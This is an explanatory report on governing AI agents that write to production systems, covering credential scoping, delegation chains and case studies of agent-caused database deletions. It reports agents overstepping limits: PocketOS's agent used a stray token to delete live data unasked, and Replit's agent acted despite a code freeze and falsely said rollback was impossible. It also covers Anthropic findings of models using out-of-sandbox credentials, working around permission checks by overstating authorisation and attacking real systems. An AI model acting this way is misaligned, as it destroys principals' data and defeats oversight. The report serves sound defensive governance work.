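# Governing AI agents that write to production databases, send email and call external services

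## What it means for an AI agent to act in a production system

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions through software tools to complete a task. Unlike a chatbot, which returns text for a person to decide what to do with, an agent with access to a company's order database, mailbox and payment account can change the order, send the message and move the money. Many companies now run agents with this kind of access, often without a person approving each step. Governing them means deciding what they may do, checking and recording what they did, repairing their mistakes and deciding who is responsible for the damage.

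A production system is the live system that real customers and staff depend on. Companies usually also keep a staging system, a copy for testing where mistakes harm nobody. An agent reads from a system when it retrieves data without changing it, and writes when it creates, alters or deletes something. Sending an email or ordering a payment also counts as a write, because it changes something outside the agent. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) sorts agents' tools similarly: perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools directly modify an external environment.

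### One complaint, step by step

Suppose a customer of an online shop writes that one of two lamps arrived broken and asks for a refund. The shop's AI support agent has four tools, which look up a customer, update an order, request a refund and send an email.

The language model receives the shop's standing instruction, which is to settle complaints about damaged goods and refund no more than $100, and the customer's email, which describes the complaint. It processes both as text, so it can treat a sentence planted in an email as an instruction. It then generates a plan to find the customer, confirm the order, mark the lamp as returned, refund $40 and reply to the customer. The agent can depart from this plan because the model receives the result of each step before choosing the next. A missing record, for example, can change the remaining steps.

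The agent carries out its plan through a tool call, a structured request to a program. To look up the customer, the model produces the tool's name and the customer's email address in a fixed format. Ordinary software around the model reads the call, attaches a credential and passes the request to the database. The credential is a secret, often a long string called a token, that the database accepts as proof of permission. The database then returns the customer's record, which includes an address and two years of orders.

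Reading a record does not change the database, but the record becomes part of the text from which the model chooses every later step. In *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) therefore point out that a database read is harmless on its own, but a read followed by an email to an outsider may be a leak, and inspecting either step alone will not reveal it.

Next the agent changes the order. The tool call carries an order number and a new status, "returned", and this time the credential must permit writing. The database returns a confirmation that one row has changed. The warehouse and accounts systems and the customer's order page now all show the lamp as returned. The confirmation shows that the database made the requested change, but not that the order number was correct.

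To issue the refund, the agent sends a request to an outside payment service through its application programming interface (API), the set of requests through which one program can use another. The request includes a credential that the payment service issued to the shop. The response might be a reference number and the word "pending", and the money arrives days later. Finally, the agent calls an email service, which confirms that it has accepted the message. The customer then reads an email in the shop's name saying that $40 is on its way. The shop can correct a database row in seconds and may be able to cancel a pending refund, but it cannot take back an email the customer has read.

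The same tools allow other divisions of labour. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) describes a progression from assisted agents, which only recommend, to "governed autonomy", in which agents work more independently within policy limits. An assisted agent would draft the reply, and a clerk would read it and send it.

### Scope and blast radius

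The scope of a credential is the set of resources and operations it permits. The lamp task needed write access to only one order, but if the shop's credential covers the whole table of 200,000 orders, one badly formed update could alter all of them. The blast radius, which is the most damage one wrong action could do with the access held, would then be all 200,000 orders.

Limits on single actions can also mislead when an agent repeats them. With a cap of $100 per refund but no cap on the number of refunds, 200,000 orders expose the shop to $20 million in refunds. Permissions also combine, so an agent that may read any customer record and email any address can send the customer list to a stranger. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) identifies the characteristic risk of agents as such sequences, in which each action is permitted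 but nobody authorised the result.

Tallam also argues that each link in a chain of delegation should hold less authority than the one before, and that the last link should have only the authority that every link shares. For example, a person may delegate to a planning agent, which delegates to another agent, which calls a tool. Most access systems check only the latest caller. In the lamp case, the customer has a right to see two years of their own orders, but the agent's credential gives access to everyone's. A customer who talks the agent into showing a neighbour's order has exploited what security engineers call a confused deputy, a program that misuses its own authority on behalf of someone who has less.

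### The parties and what each controls

Five parties have a hand in the refund.

| Party | In the example | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| User | The customer | The request and the facts in it |
| Deployer | The shop | The standing instruction, the choice of tools, the credentials it grants, the rules for approval |
| Agent provider | The company that built the support agent | The software that turns model output into tool calls, the default settings, the logs |
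| Model developer | The company that trained the language model | The training, and through it the model's tendency to choose one step over another |
| Service provider | The database host, the payment service, the email service | What each API permits, which scopes are on offer, what the response contains |

The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts. Here that is the shop, although the customer started the task. In an office, the roles of principal and requester often overlap more, as when an employee asks an agent to sort the employee's own mailbox.

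One company can fill several of these roles. A company that builds its own agent is both deployer and agent provider. Anthropic trains the Claude models and also sells Claude Code, a coding agent. As the agent provider, Anthropic set Claude Code to wait by default for the user to approve each action, but users can change this. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that experienced users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in over 40% of sessions.

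Tools can bring in another party. Many agents connect to outside systems through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for agent tools, and anyone can publish a connector. Of the 177,436 public tools in Stein's dataset, only 8,469 came from connectors that the directories marked as official, such as PayPal's or GitHub's, although official connectors accounted for 45 million of the 78 million downloads. A deployer who installs a connector not marked as official trusts code from an author who may have no contract with anyone in the table.

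Each party also sees only part of the chain. The payment service receives a valid credential and an amount, but not the complaint that prompted the request. Anthropic cannot reliably link separate API requests to one agent's session, and cannot tell whether the financial trades that Claude orders take place. This makes it harder to assign responsibility for an error.

### Neither a script nor an employee

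A shop could refund broken lamps with a script, a program with a fixed list of steps that looks up the order, checks the price, issues the refund and sends a template message. A programmer wrote every step, and a colleague can read them all. An agent instead chooses its steps at run time. Kaptein and colleagues have seen tasks take anything from a handful of steps to thousands, and the same agent may follow different paths on the same task. A successful run in staging covers only the paths that occurred in that run, so it gives much weaker assurance about production than the same test gives for a script.

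The shop is paying for this flexibility. The agent can cope with a customer who complains about two orders at once and gets both order numbers wrong. Many deployers still restrict their agents. Stein cites a survey in which 68% did so, typically allowing no more than ten steps before a person intervened.

Like an AI agent, a support clerk decides what to do as a case unfolds, and companies have long trusted clerks with orders and refunds. Much of that trust depends on clerks working slowly enough for others to catch their mistakes. A clerk who misreads the returns policy might issue thirty wrong refunds before a supervisor notices, while an agent with the same misreading could issue thousands overnight. The error may also affect other companies, since many agents run on the same few language models and, as Stein notes, a failure in a widely used model spreads to every agent built on it.

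An AI agent has no legal responsibility of its own, so when it deletes a live database, as agents have done, a person or a company has to answer for it. A clerk, by contrast, has duties under a contract, can be fired and may in some cases have to answer in court.

### What the agent can do, and what the shop will tolerate

Capability governance covers what the agent is able to do, including which tools it has, what its credentials permit and how many refunds it can issue in an hour. Risk governance covers which harms the organisation tolerates, who watches for them and who is accountable for them. An engineer can work out much of what the agent is able to do by reading configuration files, but management has to decide how much risk to accept in exchange for faster replies to customers.

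Kaptein and colleagues state the general aim as getting as much useful work as possible from the agents while keeping the expected cost of violations within an acceptable bound. Expected cost is the sum, over all possible errors, of each error's probability times its cost. Suppose the support agent handles 1,000 complaints a day, each involving one refund and four tool calls. If one refund in 200 is wrong and each mistake costs $40, the shop loses $200 a day. Suppose also that one tool call in a million wrecks the order table, and that repair costs $2 million. At 4,000 calls a day, this happens about once in 250 days, for an expected cost of $8,000 a day, forty times the loss from wrong refunds.

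Capability governance can remove the expensive error. If the tool can change only one order per call and cannot delete anything, the agent has no way to wreck the table in a single call, and it loses nothing that the task requires. The wrong refunds are different, because an agent that cannot refund is no use here. Someone has to accept the $200, check that it stays near $200 and deal with the customers on the wrong end of it. (An average is also a poor guide for a shop that a single $2 million loss would bankrupt.)

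A company can easily mistake an instruction for a restriction, as the $100 refund limit shows. Writing the limit into the standing instruction makes larger refunds less likely, but Kaptein and colleagues stress that a prompt cannot stop an action once the model has chosen it. If the refund tool itself rejects anything above $100, the limit holds whatever text the model generates.

### How widely agents hold write access

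The 2026 surveys measure things close to write access, but not write access itself. *Share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes falls* (Plumb, 2026) describes the closest, VentureBeat's August survey. Among respondents whose organisations deploy autonomous agents, 56% said that they already allow certain production changes based on automated evaluation results alone, with no human review, or are engineering their systems to allow this within a year. That was down from 75% in July. The 56% combines organisations that already allow such changes with those that plan to, and it leaves out those whose agents write to production only after a person approves. The 19-point fall in one month may also partly reflect differences in who responded.

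*Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) describes its survey method clearly. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit organisation, surveyed 228 IT and security professionals online in January 2026. Aembit, which sells access management for AI agents, paid for the work and helped to write the questions. Agents interacted with internal applications or APIs at 56% of the organisations and with data platforms at 37%. Only 15% of respondents said that agents were not used in production. The answers are a little rough, since a larger share, 18%, reported no agents at all, and "interact" covers reading as well as writing. Of the respondents, 74% agreed that agents often receive more access than their tasks need.

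The same ambiguity affects a more striking number from Liquibase (2026), which sells tools for managing database changes. Its survey of 426 people in its own community found AI interacting with production databases at 96.5% of organisations.

Most US businesses do not use AI of any kind, let alone agents. A nationally representative survey put the share using AI at 17% to 20% between December 2025 and May 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). By December 2026 it was about a quarter, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. Agents are concentrated in big companies. In McKinsey's global survey, reported in *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), 40% of respondents from organisations with revenues above $1 billion said they were scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Among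 smaller organisations, the share stayed at 22%.

Records of tool use are less vague than survey answers, but they also have gaps. Stein found that action tools rose from 27% to 65% of agent-tool usage between November 2024 and February 2026, measured by downloads of the connectors. Downloads show that a developer installed a tool, but not whether an agent called it. Software-related tools made up 90% of the total, and an agent that edits a file on a programmer's laptop counts as acting even though it doesn't touch a production system.

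Anthropic examined a sample of 998,481 tool calls from its public API. About 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way. Only 0.8% of the calls, or about 8,000, appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. The sample covers only one developer's traffic, and Claude, which classified the calls, could not see any review that took place elsewhere in a customer's systems.

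## How routine tasks ended in deleted data

On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent used a single API request to delete the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use to handle reservations, payments and vehicles. Irreversible actions were rare in Anthropic's sample of tool calls, but this deletion left rental desks without three months of bookings on Saturday morning.

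The company's founder, Jer Crane, described the deletion on X the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Railway, which hosted the database, gave its version the following Tuesday in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by its employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) found no statement from Cursor, which makes the coding tool, or from Anthropic, whose Claude Opus 4.6 model the tool was running. Crane is therefore the main source for what the agent did before its request reached Railway.

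### The PocketOS deletion

The agent was working on what Crane calls a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment when it ran into a credential mismatch, meaning a login detail was not the one the system expected. A script would normally have stopped there with an error. Although nobody had asked it to delete anything, the agent instead tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, Railway's name for the storage that holds a database's files.

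To do this, the agent needed a credential that Railway would accept. It found an API token in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web addresses for PocketOS's services through Railway's command-line tool. He had not known that it could also delete production storage.

The agent then sent Railway a request containing the token, the operation volumeDelete and the identifier of a volume. Nothing in the request stated whether the volume belonged to staging or production. It belonged to production. When Crane later asked for an explanation, the agent produced text about having guessed that the deletion would affect staging only. (A model generates such a "confession" after the event, so it is weak evidence of what led to the request.)

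Railway's API accepted the token and carried out the deletion immediately, with no confirmation step. Abdelwahab concedes that the API offered no way to undo it, although the same deletion in Railway's web dashboard would have taken effect only after 48 hours. The backups listed for the volume disappeared too. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds, which Abdelwahab neither confirms nor disputes.

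By Crane's account, people arrived the next morning to collect rental cars, and the firms had no record of them. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping customers rebuild later bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Businesses that had signed up during those three months were missing from the restored database, though the payment service Stripe was still billing them.

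Crane wrote that more than 30 hours had passed without Railway telling him whether it could recover the data. By then his customers were working again, with large gaps in their records, and the missing data came back about two days after the deletion. Retellings often misreport the 30 hours as the length of the outage, as in OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the organisation's incident monitor. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports the recovery correctly but describes Cursor as Railway's product and puts the deletion on the wrong day.

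### Where Crane and Railway disagree

The main dispute is whether the token's access could have been narrower. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be limited by operation, environment or resource, so every token was "effectively root", with full powers. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed and that this one had access to the whole account, the widest access Railway offers. He admitted that the process for creating a token did not make the choice obvious.

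On environments, Railway is right. A copy of Railway's *Public API Reference* from before the deletion already describes a project token that works only in one environment of one project. On operations, Crane has the better case. The current version, Railway's *Public API*, lists tokens for an account, a workspace or a single environment, but no token from the dashboard that permits changing web addresses and forbids deleting storage. (Outside apps can ask a user for specific permissions by another route.)

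A project token might not have suited Crane's task. According to a reply on Railway's support forum, project tokens set in the command-line tool support only deployment commands. If the web addresses belonged to the production environment, as seems likely, a token for that environment would probably have given access to the production volume too. So although the documentation supports Abdelwahab's claim that "the right scope existed", it is doubtful that this scope would have worked for the job PocketOS needed done. Neither side disputes that the token actually used had far more power than the job required.

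They also describe the backups differently. Crane complained that Railway kept them in the same volume as the data, and he quoted a warning that does appear in a list of caveats in Railway's *Backups* documentation: "Wiping a volume deletes all backups." Abdelwahab says the deletion spread to the backups and made them "look unavailable" in the dashboard. He adds that Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site for every customer, including those who have not set up backups. He does not say which copy Railway used for the recovery. Either way, Crane could not see a recent backup or restore one himself.

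Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News that his team restored the data 30 minutes after connecting with Crane, and Crane gave the same figure. Most of the two days therefore went on reaching someone who could solve the problem. It is unclear why this took so long, because Crane's accounts of when Cooper learned of the deletion are hard to reconcile. In his first post, Crane wrote that he had alerted Cooper publicly within ten minutes and that Cooper had replied that such a deletion "1000% shouldn't be possible". After the recovery, Crane said that Cooper had stepped in the moment he found out.

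Crane also blamed Cursor, which advertises guardrails against destructive actions. He said that his project's rules and Cursor's own instructions both told the agent to avoid such actions. The agent quoted two rules in its explanation. The first was never to guess, and the agent wrote that it had broken this rule. The second prohibits destructive commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code, unless the user asks for them. Deleting a storage volume through a hosting company's API is arguably outside the wording of the git rule, though it goes against the rule's purpose. Even if the rule had named volumes, it would only have been an instruction, and the token would still have allowed the deletion.

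### Three more deletions and a disputed one

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with an agent from Replit, a company that sells a tool for building software with AI. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software, but the agent still ran a database command that wiped live records of more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. Lemkin published the exchanges, and Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly acknowledged the deletion, but the reason for it is less certain. The agent's later text mentioned a query that had returned no data, which made the database look empty. The agent also told Lemkin that he could not roll the database back to an earlier state, but the rollback worked when he tried it.

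The DataTalks.Club deletion, which became public in March 2026, began when Alexey Grigorev, who runs the online course community, was using Claude Code to set up another website on the community's Amazon cloud infrastructure. He managed that infrastructure with Terraform, a program that creates and removes servers and databases according to a written description. Terraform keeps a file listing what it has already built, and Grigorev had left that file on his old computer. Without it, Terraform began to build duplicates. Grigorev stopped the process, asked the agent to clean up the duplicates and supplied the old file. The agent then ran Terraform's destroy command, which removed everything listed in the file, including the live course platform.

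*Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots* (NewMaxx, 2026) repeats a headline reporting the loss of two and a half years of records. The automatic snapshots, which are copies of the database taken at set times, were also deleted. Amazon's support staff found a copy that Grigorev could not see and restored it about a day later. Grigorev is the only source for this sequence of events, but he blamed his own reliance on the agent, which makes a self-serving account less likely.

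A developer's Reddit post is the only first-hand source for the July 2026 case, *Incident 1676* in the AI Incident Database. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*, gives the fullest retelling. The developer had connected Claude Opus 5, running in Claude Code, to the live database of a personal website and let it fix problems with the database's structure unsupervised. The agent used Prisma, a tool that helps programs work with databases, to compare the current structure with an older set of changes. To make this comparison, Prisma replays the old changes in a disposable "shadow database", and the agent gave it the live database's address to use for this.

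Madden (2026) explains in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, published on Prisma's own blog, that Prisma empties a shadow database at the start of every run without asking. Prisma therefore emptied the live database and rebuilt it from the old changes. The reset hit all 22 tables, whose contents included users, reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools. Two tables disappeared entirely because the old changes predated them. The developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content. Madden confirms that Prisma can fail in this way, but he relies on posts on X for the event itself.

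An AI agent may not have caused the loss of the Swedish television season. On 14 October 2026 the newspaper Aftonbladet reported, citing unnamed sources, that the production company Mastiff had given an AI agent access to the server holding the finished second season of *The Challenge Sverige*, and that the agent had deleted the season. The sources said many hundreds of days of work were lost, according to a summary in *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026). The broadcaster, TV4, at first confirmed only a "technical breakdown".

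TV4's programme director, Mia Lindqvist, then denied that an AI agent had acted independently and blamed human error and a failed backup. Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*, noted that her wording did not quite rule out AI involvement. But within days, TV4's investigation found human error and no AI involvement, according to Priestley (2026), in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*. The raw footage survived, so the season could be recut, and its premiere moved from November to 2027. Because a named person stands behind TV4's finding but not the original claim, the incident is better evidence about backups than about agents.

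### The steps the cases share

The PocketOS case has five elements that recur in the other agent cases. The agent met an obstacle and guessed how to get past it. Its access was wider than the task required, the service that received the request did not check it, and the same action could also reach the backups.

| Case | Obstacle | Guess | Access wider than the task | Check at the service | Backups |
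|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Credential mismatch | The deletion would affect staging only | Yes, through a token the agent found | None on the API | Visible ones lost, data later recovered |
| Replit | A query returned no data | The database was empty | Yes, despite the code freeze | None that stopped the command | Rollback worked |
| DataTalks.Club | Duplicate infrastructure | The file covered only what had to go | Yes, including the live platform | Deletion protection was off | Snapshots lost, a hidden copy survived |
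| July 2026 | Faulty database structure | The live database could serve as the disposable one | Yes, granted by the developer | None | Most content recovered or rebuilt |
| Swedish season | Not known | Not known | Not known | Not known | Failed |

The agents' guesses at Replit and DataTalks.Club are inferred from what the agents did and wrote. The July case also fits the first step poorly, because repairing the database's structure was the task itself, not an obstacle to another task.

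The cases differ most in how the agent got its access. Replit's agent, Grigorev's and the one in July used access that their owners or the product had given them, but the PocketOS agent used a token that nobody had given it. A manager who had listed the tools connected to that agent would have missed the token, because it was in a file.

The safeguards also differed. Grigorev could have turned on deletion protection, which makes Amazon refuse to delete a database, but he did so only afterwards. PocketOS had no such option for this request. Madden describes another case, in which a request to change one field ended with 87 deleted tables. The tool had a check, but when it blocked a command, the error message named the option that would override it. An agent trying to finish a task can treat using that option as the next step.

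The Replit incident is the clearest exception on backups. The agent deleted the live records but could not reach the means of restoring them, so Lemkin recovered them himself. Crane and Grigorev both had to wait for a service provider to find a copy they could not see.

An agent chooses its steps as it goes, so a deployer cannot rule out obstacles or guesses, but people can set access, checks and backups in advance. At PocketOS, Railway would have refused the request if the token had lacked permission to delete volumes. If the API had had the same 48-hour delay as the dashboard, Crane could have cancelled the deletion. With a recent backup of his own stored elsewhere, he could have started restoring the data that afternoon.

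Madden goes further and argues that such losses "aren't really agent failures" but failures of tools that were always dangerous. He has a point, since Prisma would also have emptied the live database for a person who pasted in the wrong address. But he leaves out how the agent at PocketOS went from a login problem to deleting storage, a step no tool had suggested. His argument also suits his employer, whose post promotes a new version of Prisma without the shadow database. Abdelwahab puts more emphasis on the agent's misreading of its task and recommends Railway's own agent. Crane says less about the token that PocketOS kept in a file than about the two companies that sold him their products.

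Five well-known cases cannot show how often these steps lead to a loss. People heard about them because the damage was large or seemed to be. When a service refuses a deletion, or a developer restores last night's backup, the incident usually goes unreported. Agents may meet the same obstacles and make the same guesses every day without losing any data.

### What the incident counts measure

Larger collections of cases avoid the problem of arguing from five stories, but they inherit the problem of which stories people tell.

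The AI Incident Database takes submissions from the public, and editors group reports of the same event under one number. Its entry on the July case lists three reports, but these are not three independent confirmations, because one is the developer's Reddit post and the other two are later write-ups by people who were not there. One write-up dates the event to early August, although Antipov had already published his article on 30 July. The editors also treat incidents with the same causes, harms and AI system as variants of the first one reported, so the number of incidents might not change if 50 more developers lost databases in the same way.

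The OECD's monitor, which draws on news coverage, has a different weakness. The description in its PocketOS entry reports the loss of "all backups" and significant data loss. That was a fair summary of Crane's first post, but it omits Railway's recovery of the data. The entry is still usable for counting deletions, but including it in a total of permanent losses would make that total too high.

Other collections count different things. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, identified 698 incidents in posts that users shared on X between October 2025 and March 2026. It was looking for scheming, meaning signs that an AI system was covertly working against its users' wishes. That category includes deception that deletes no data, and it can exclude accidental deletions of whole databases. The method also depends on people posting about their incidents, which a bank with a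 damaged customer database is unlikely to do.

Cyera, which sells data-security software, has compiled 188 cases. Dataiku, which sells software for building and managing AI, has surveyed firms in the UK. Both companies benefit when customers worry about agents, so they have a reason to define an incident broadly, though this doesn't make their numbers false. The survey also counts firms, while Cyera's list counts cases. A firm with one incident in ten agent actions and a firm with one in ten million would both tell a survey that they had had an incident.

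Calculating a failure rate from these totals, or from any total in the Agent Incident Registry, a list devoted to agents, requires knowing how many actions agents took. Suppose all 188 of Cyera's cases were wrong deletions and the list was complete. The failure rate would be about one in 5,300 if agents had carried out a million deletions in that time, and about one in 5.3 million if they had carried out a billion. A company might reasonably keep agents away from its database at the first rate and let them in, with good backups, at the second.

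Growth in the number of reported incidents is just as hard to interpret. That number is roughly the product of how many actions agents take, the share that go wrong, and the share of failures that somebody reports. If agents do four times as much work and people become twice as likely to post about failures, reports rise eightfold even though the agents are just as reliable as before, and reports could still rise if the agents improved.

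Anthropic's sample of tool calls has the opposite gap. It supplies a number of actions, but not the number of them that were mistakes.

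## Deciding what an agent can reach and when to widen it

Written instructions don't change what an agent's credentials allow it to do. At PocketOS, the coding agent had written rules against destructive actions, but the token it found allowed them.

The model has to interpret an instruction together with the task, the files it has read and any error messages, and it chooses its next step from all of that text. For example, a rule against deleting customer data does not specify whether customer data includes duplicate records or a volume that looks like a test copy. Abdelwahab points out that an agent acts on its interpretation of a task, which can drift.

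The service enforces a credential regardless of how the model interprets it. A database, for example, refuses any operation that the credential does not permit. But it cannot check whether a permitted request is sensible. The lamp shop's database can stop the support agent from deleting an order, but it cannot check whether the lamp was really broken. The shop has to address that question in the agent's instructions, and use the credential to block actions that the agent should never take under any interpretation of its task.

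### How far models keep to their limits

In November 2026 Anthropic reported how often its models used access that testers had not meant them to have. The tests ran in a sandbox that Anthropic had deliberately weakened. A sandbox is a closed environment meant to keep software away from everything outside it. Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. Opus 5.5 did so in 3.3% and the older Mythos 5 in 39%. Most deployers cannot get Mythos, but Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the generally available Fable 5.2 as the same underlying model with stronger safeguards.

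A weakened sandbox is useful for comparing models. In a strong one, a model that would use a stray credential gets the same result as one that would leave it alone, because both stay inside. The fall from 39% to 3.1% is good evidence that the newer model is less inclined to exploit such a weakness.

The 3.1% rate is much less useful for predicting misuse in production, because the testers decided how often the agent had a chance to misuse a credential. If one in 50 of the shop's 1,000 daily complaints exposed a credential meant for something else, and the agent used it 3.1% of the time, there would be about four misuses a week. If every complaint exposed one, there would be 31 a day.

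A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Anthropic checked for this in a separate audit of Mythos 5.2, using readouts of the model's internal state. In 43% of transcripts, the model appeared to treat the situation as a test and to let that affect a real choice, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. The blogger cheema objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026) that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes behaviour. Without an estimate, we can't tell whether the 3.1% figure should be adjusted up or down.

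Monitoring real work avoids that problem, though it measures something different. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 reports that monitoring inside the company found the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. Very occasionally, it started other agents with permission checks switched off. In these cases, the model was trying to finish the user's task. They made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions (single responses from the model). A long task can take a hundred completions, so a rate just under 0.01% could still affect nearly one such task in 100. The monitoring may also have missed some cases.

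The most serious departures came in cybersecurity tests that asked models to break into simulated systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet. Researchers later edited one transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 still attacked them, while acknowledging a greater possibility of harm.

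In another test at the UK government's AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that the institute had deliberately enabled internet access and that the usual cyber safeguards were off.

These rates do not carry over to a shop, because a refund agent has no orders to attack a network. But a shop can make the same kind of configuration mistake. The testers described the network incorrectly, and a shop can just as easily tell its agent that it is working in staging when its credential gives it access to production.

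### Building the access

A deployer first has to know which agents it has. *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (Elsayed and Jones, 2026) reports that nearly all of the ten governance practitioners and experts interviewed wanted an inventory that lists each agent, its owner, where it runs and whether it is active. Some companies have thousands of agents, many of them built by employees with no technical background. The interviewees also wanted a card for each agent recording its tools, its level of autonomy and evidence that it has no more access than it needs. Both researchers work for Credo AI, which sells AI governance software and so has a commercial interest in inventories. The case for an inventory is still strong, because nobody can revoke the access of an agent they don't know exists. To catch a token like the one at PocketOS, the inventory would also have to include credentials that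 the agent could find on its machine.

Each agent also needs its own identity, meaning an account that no person or other agent uses. Many agents instead run under the account of whoever built them. A healthcare governance professional told Elsayed and Jones that if someone with access to patient records builds an agent and shares it with a colleague who has no such access, the colleague can read the records by asking the agent. With a separate account, the agent doesn't inherit all of the builder's rights, and the company can shut it off without locking out a person or other agents.

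The deployer then sets the scope of that account by resource, operation and environment. For a damaged lamp, the resource is one customer's orders, the operation is changing an order's status, and the environment is production. In the PostgreSQL database, an administrator can let the account read the orders table and update only its status column, without letting it delete anything. Row-level security can also limit the account to the orders of the customer whose complaint is open, so one bad update could damage a handful of orders instead of 200,000. This works only if ordinary software, not the model, tells the database which customer that is, because a mistaken or manipulated model could supply another customer's number.

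Tokens should expire soon after the job that needed them. The token at PocketOS was left over from an earlier job, and if it had lasted only an hour, it would probably have stopped working before the agent found it. Expiry doesn't prevent mistakes during the job, because the agent can delete data as long as its token is valid.

The deployer also has to decide where to keep the agent's credentials. A coding agent running under a programmer's login can usually read every file the programmer can, including old configuration files that contain tokens. The deployer can run the agent in a container, a closed-off environment that holds only the project's files, and keep the credentials in a separate program outside it. The agent sends its requests to that program, which attaches the token and forwards them. Because the token never reaches the model, the model cannot copy it into an email or use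 it with another service. The agent can still misuse any request the program allows, so limiting the token's permissions still matters.

### Railway's four kinds of access

Railway offers account, workspace and project tokens. It also supports OAuth, a standard that lets a user grant an outside app specific permissions. Suppose a web agency has two Railway workspaces with five projects each. Every project has a staging and a production environment, with one database in each.

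| Access | Databases within reach | Live databases within reach |
|---|---|---|
| Account token | 20 | 10 |
| Workspace token | 10 | 5 |
| Project token for production | 1 | 1 |
| Project token for staging | 1 | 0 |
| OAuth | Depends on what the user grants | Depends on what the user grants |

An agency that replaces its account token with a workspace token halves the damage an agent can do, but it could still lose five clients' live databases. A project token gives an agent working on staging no access to the live databases. With one, the PocketOS agent's request would have failed, though the agent might still have damaged a test copy.

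The production row is less reassuring, because a project token does not restrict operations and can still be enough to destroy the one live database it covers. Railway's Guardrails feature lets administrators disable certain actions for other members of a workspace. When Abdelwahab wrote, it covered two actions, both ways of opening a service to the public internet, and did not cover deletion.

The agency would still have to choose the narrow token. A service provider can encourage that by making the narrowest token the default and asking for a reason before issuing a wider one.

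### Acting on someone else's behalf

OAuth lets a user give an agent limited access to a service without sharing a password. The agent's software sends the user to the service's own login page, where the service lists the permissions requested. If the user agrees, the service issues a token limited to those permissions, and the user can later revoke the token without changing the password. The weak point is the consent page, because a user who wants the agent to start work may approve a long list without reading it, and the token will then allow everything on that list.

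The Model Context Protocol uses OAuth for connectors that run on a remote server. The protocol's 2025 rules require such a server to accept only tokens issued for it and forbid it to pass them to another service. Without those rules, a dishonest connector could collect a user's token and use it elsewhere. Under the same rules, connectors that run on the user's own machine should instead take credentials from their environment. This often means a settings file, which again leaves the deployer with a secret where the agent may find it.

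Railway's remote MCP server uses OAuth. The user logs in through a browser and picks the workspaces and projects that the agent may manage. The tokens are short-lived, none stays on disk, and the agent gets a fixed set of tools. Abdelwahab concludes that an agent cannot "go rogue", which is too strong, because the agent could still use one of those tools on the wrong project among those the user picked. The setup also doesn't remove an old account token from a file on the same machine.

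Any program that acts for others can become a confused deputy. The programmer Norm Hardy named the problem in 1988 with a story about a compiler, a program that translates code. The compiler had permission to write to a protected directory, which held its usage statistics and the company's billing file. A user who had no right to change the billing file asked the compiler to save some output under that file's name, and the compiler overwrote the billing records. As Tallam explains, the error is treating the power to act as if it determined what to act on. An AI agent with a broad credential is in the same position whenever a customer, a colleague or a web page supplies the name of the record to change.

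Tallam's remedy is to calculate an agent's authority from the whole chain of delegation. Suppose a manager may read, change and refund orders, and lets a planning agent read and change them. The planning agent passes the work to a second agent, built by another team, whose own account may read, change and refund orders and send email. In this chain, the second agent may only read and change orders. It cannot issue refunds, because the planning agent had no such right to pass on. Under the same rule, the healthcare colleague could use the shared agent to see only what both people were allowed to see.

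The chain has to start with the shop, which has the right to issue refunds. If it started with the customer, who has no such right, the agent could never refund anyone. The customer's identity should decide only which orders the agent can reach.

Existing standards support part of this. Token Exchange, an OAuth extension that the Internet Engineering Task Force published in 2020, lets a token name both a person and the program acting for that person. The token can also list earlier programs in the chain, but services must ignore those when deciding on access. Macaroons, a type of credential, are closer to the chain model, and Tallam calls them its closest ancestor. Anyone holding a macaroon can add a restriction before passing it on, and no later holder can remove that restriction.

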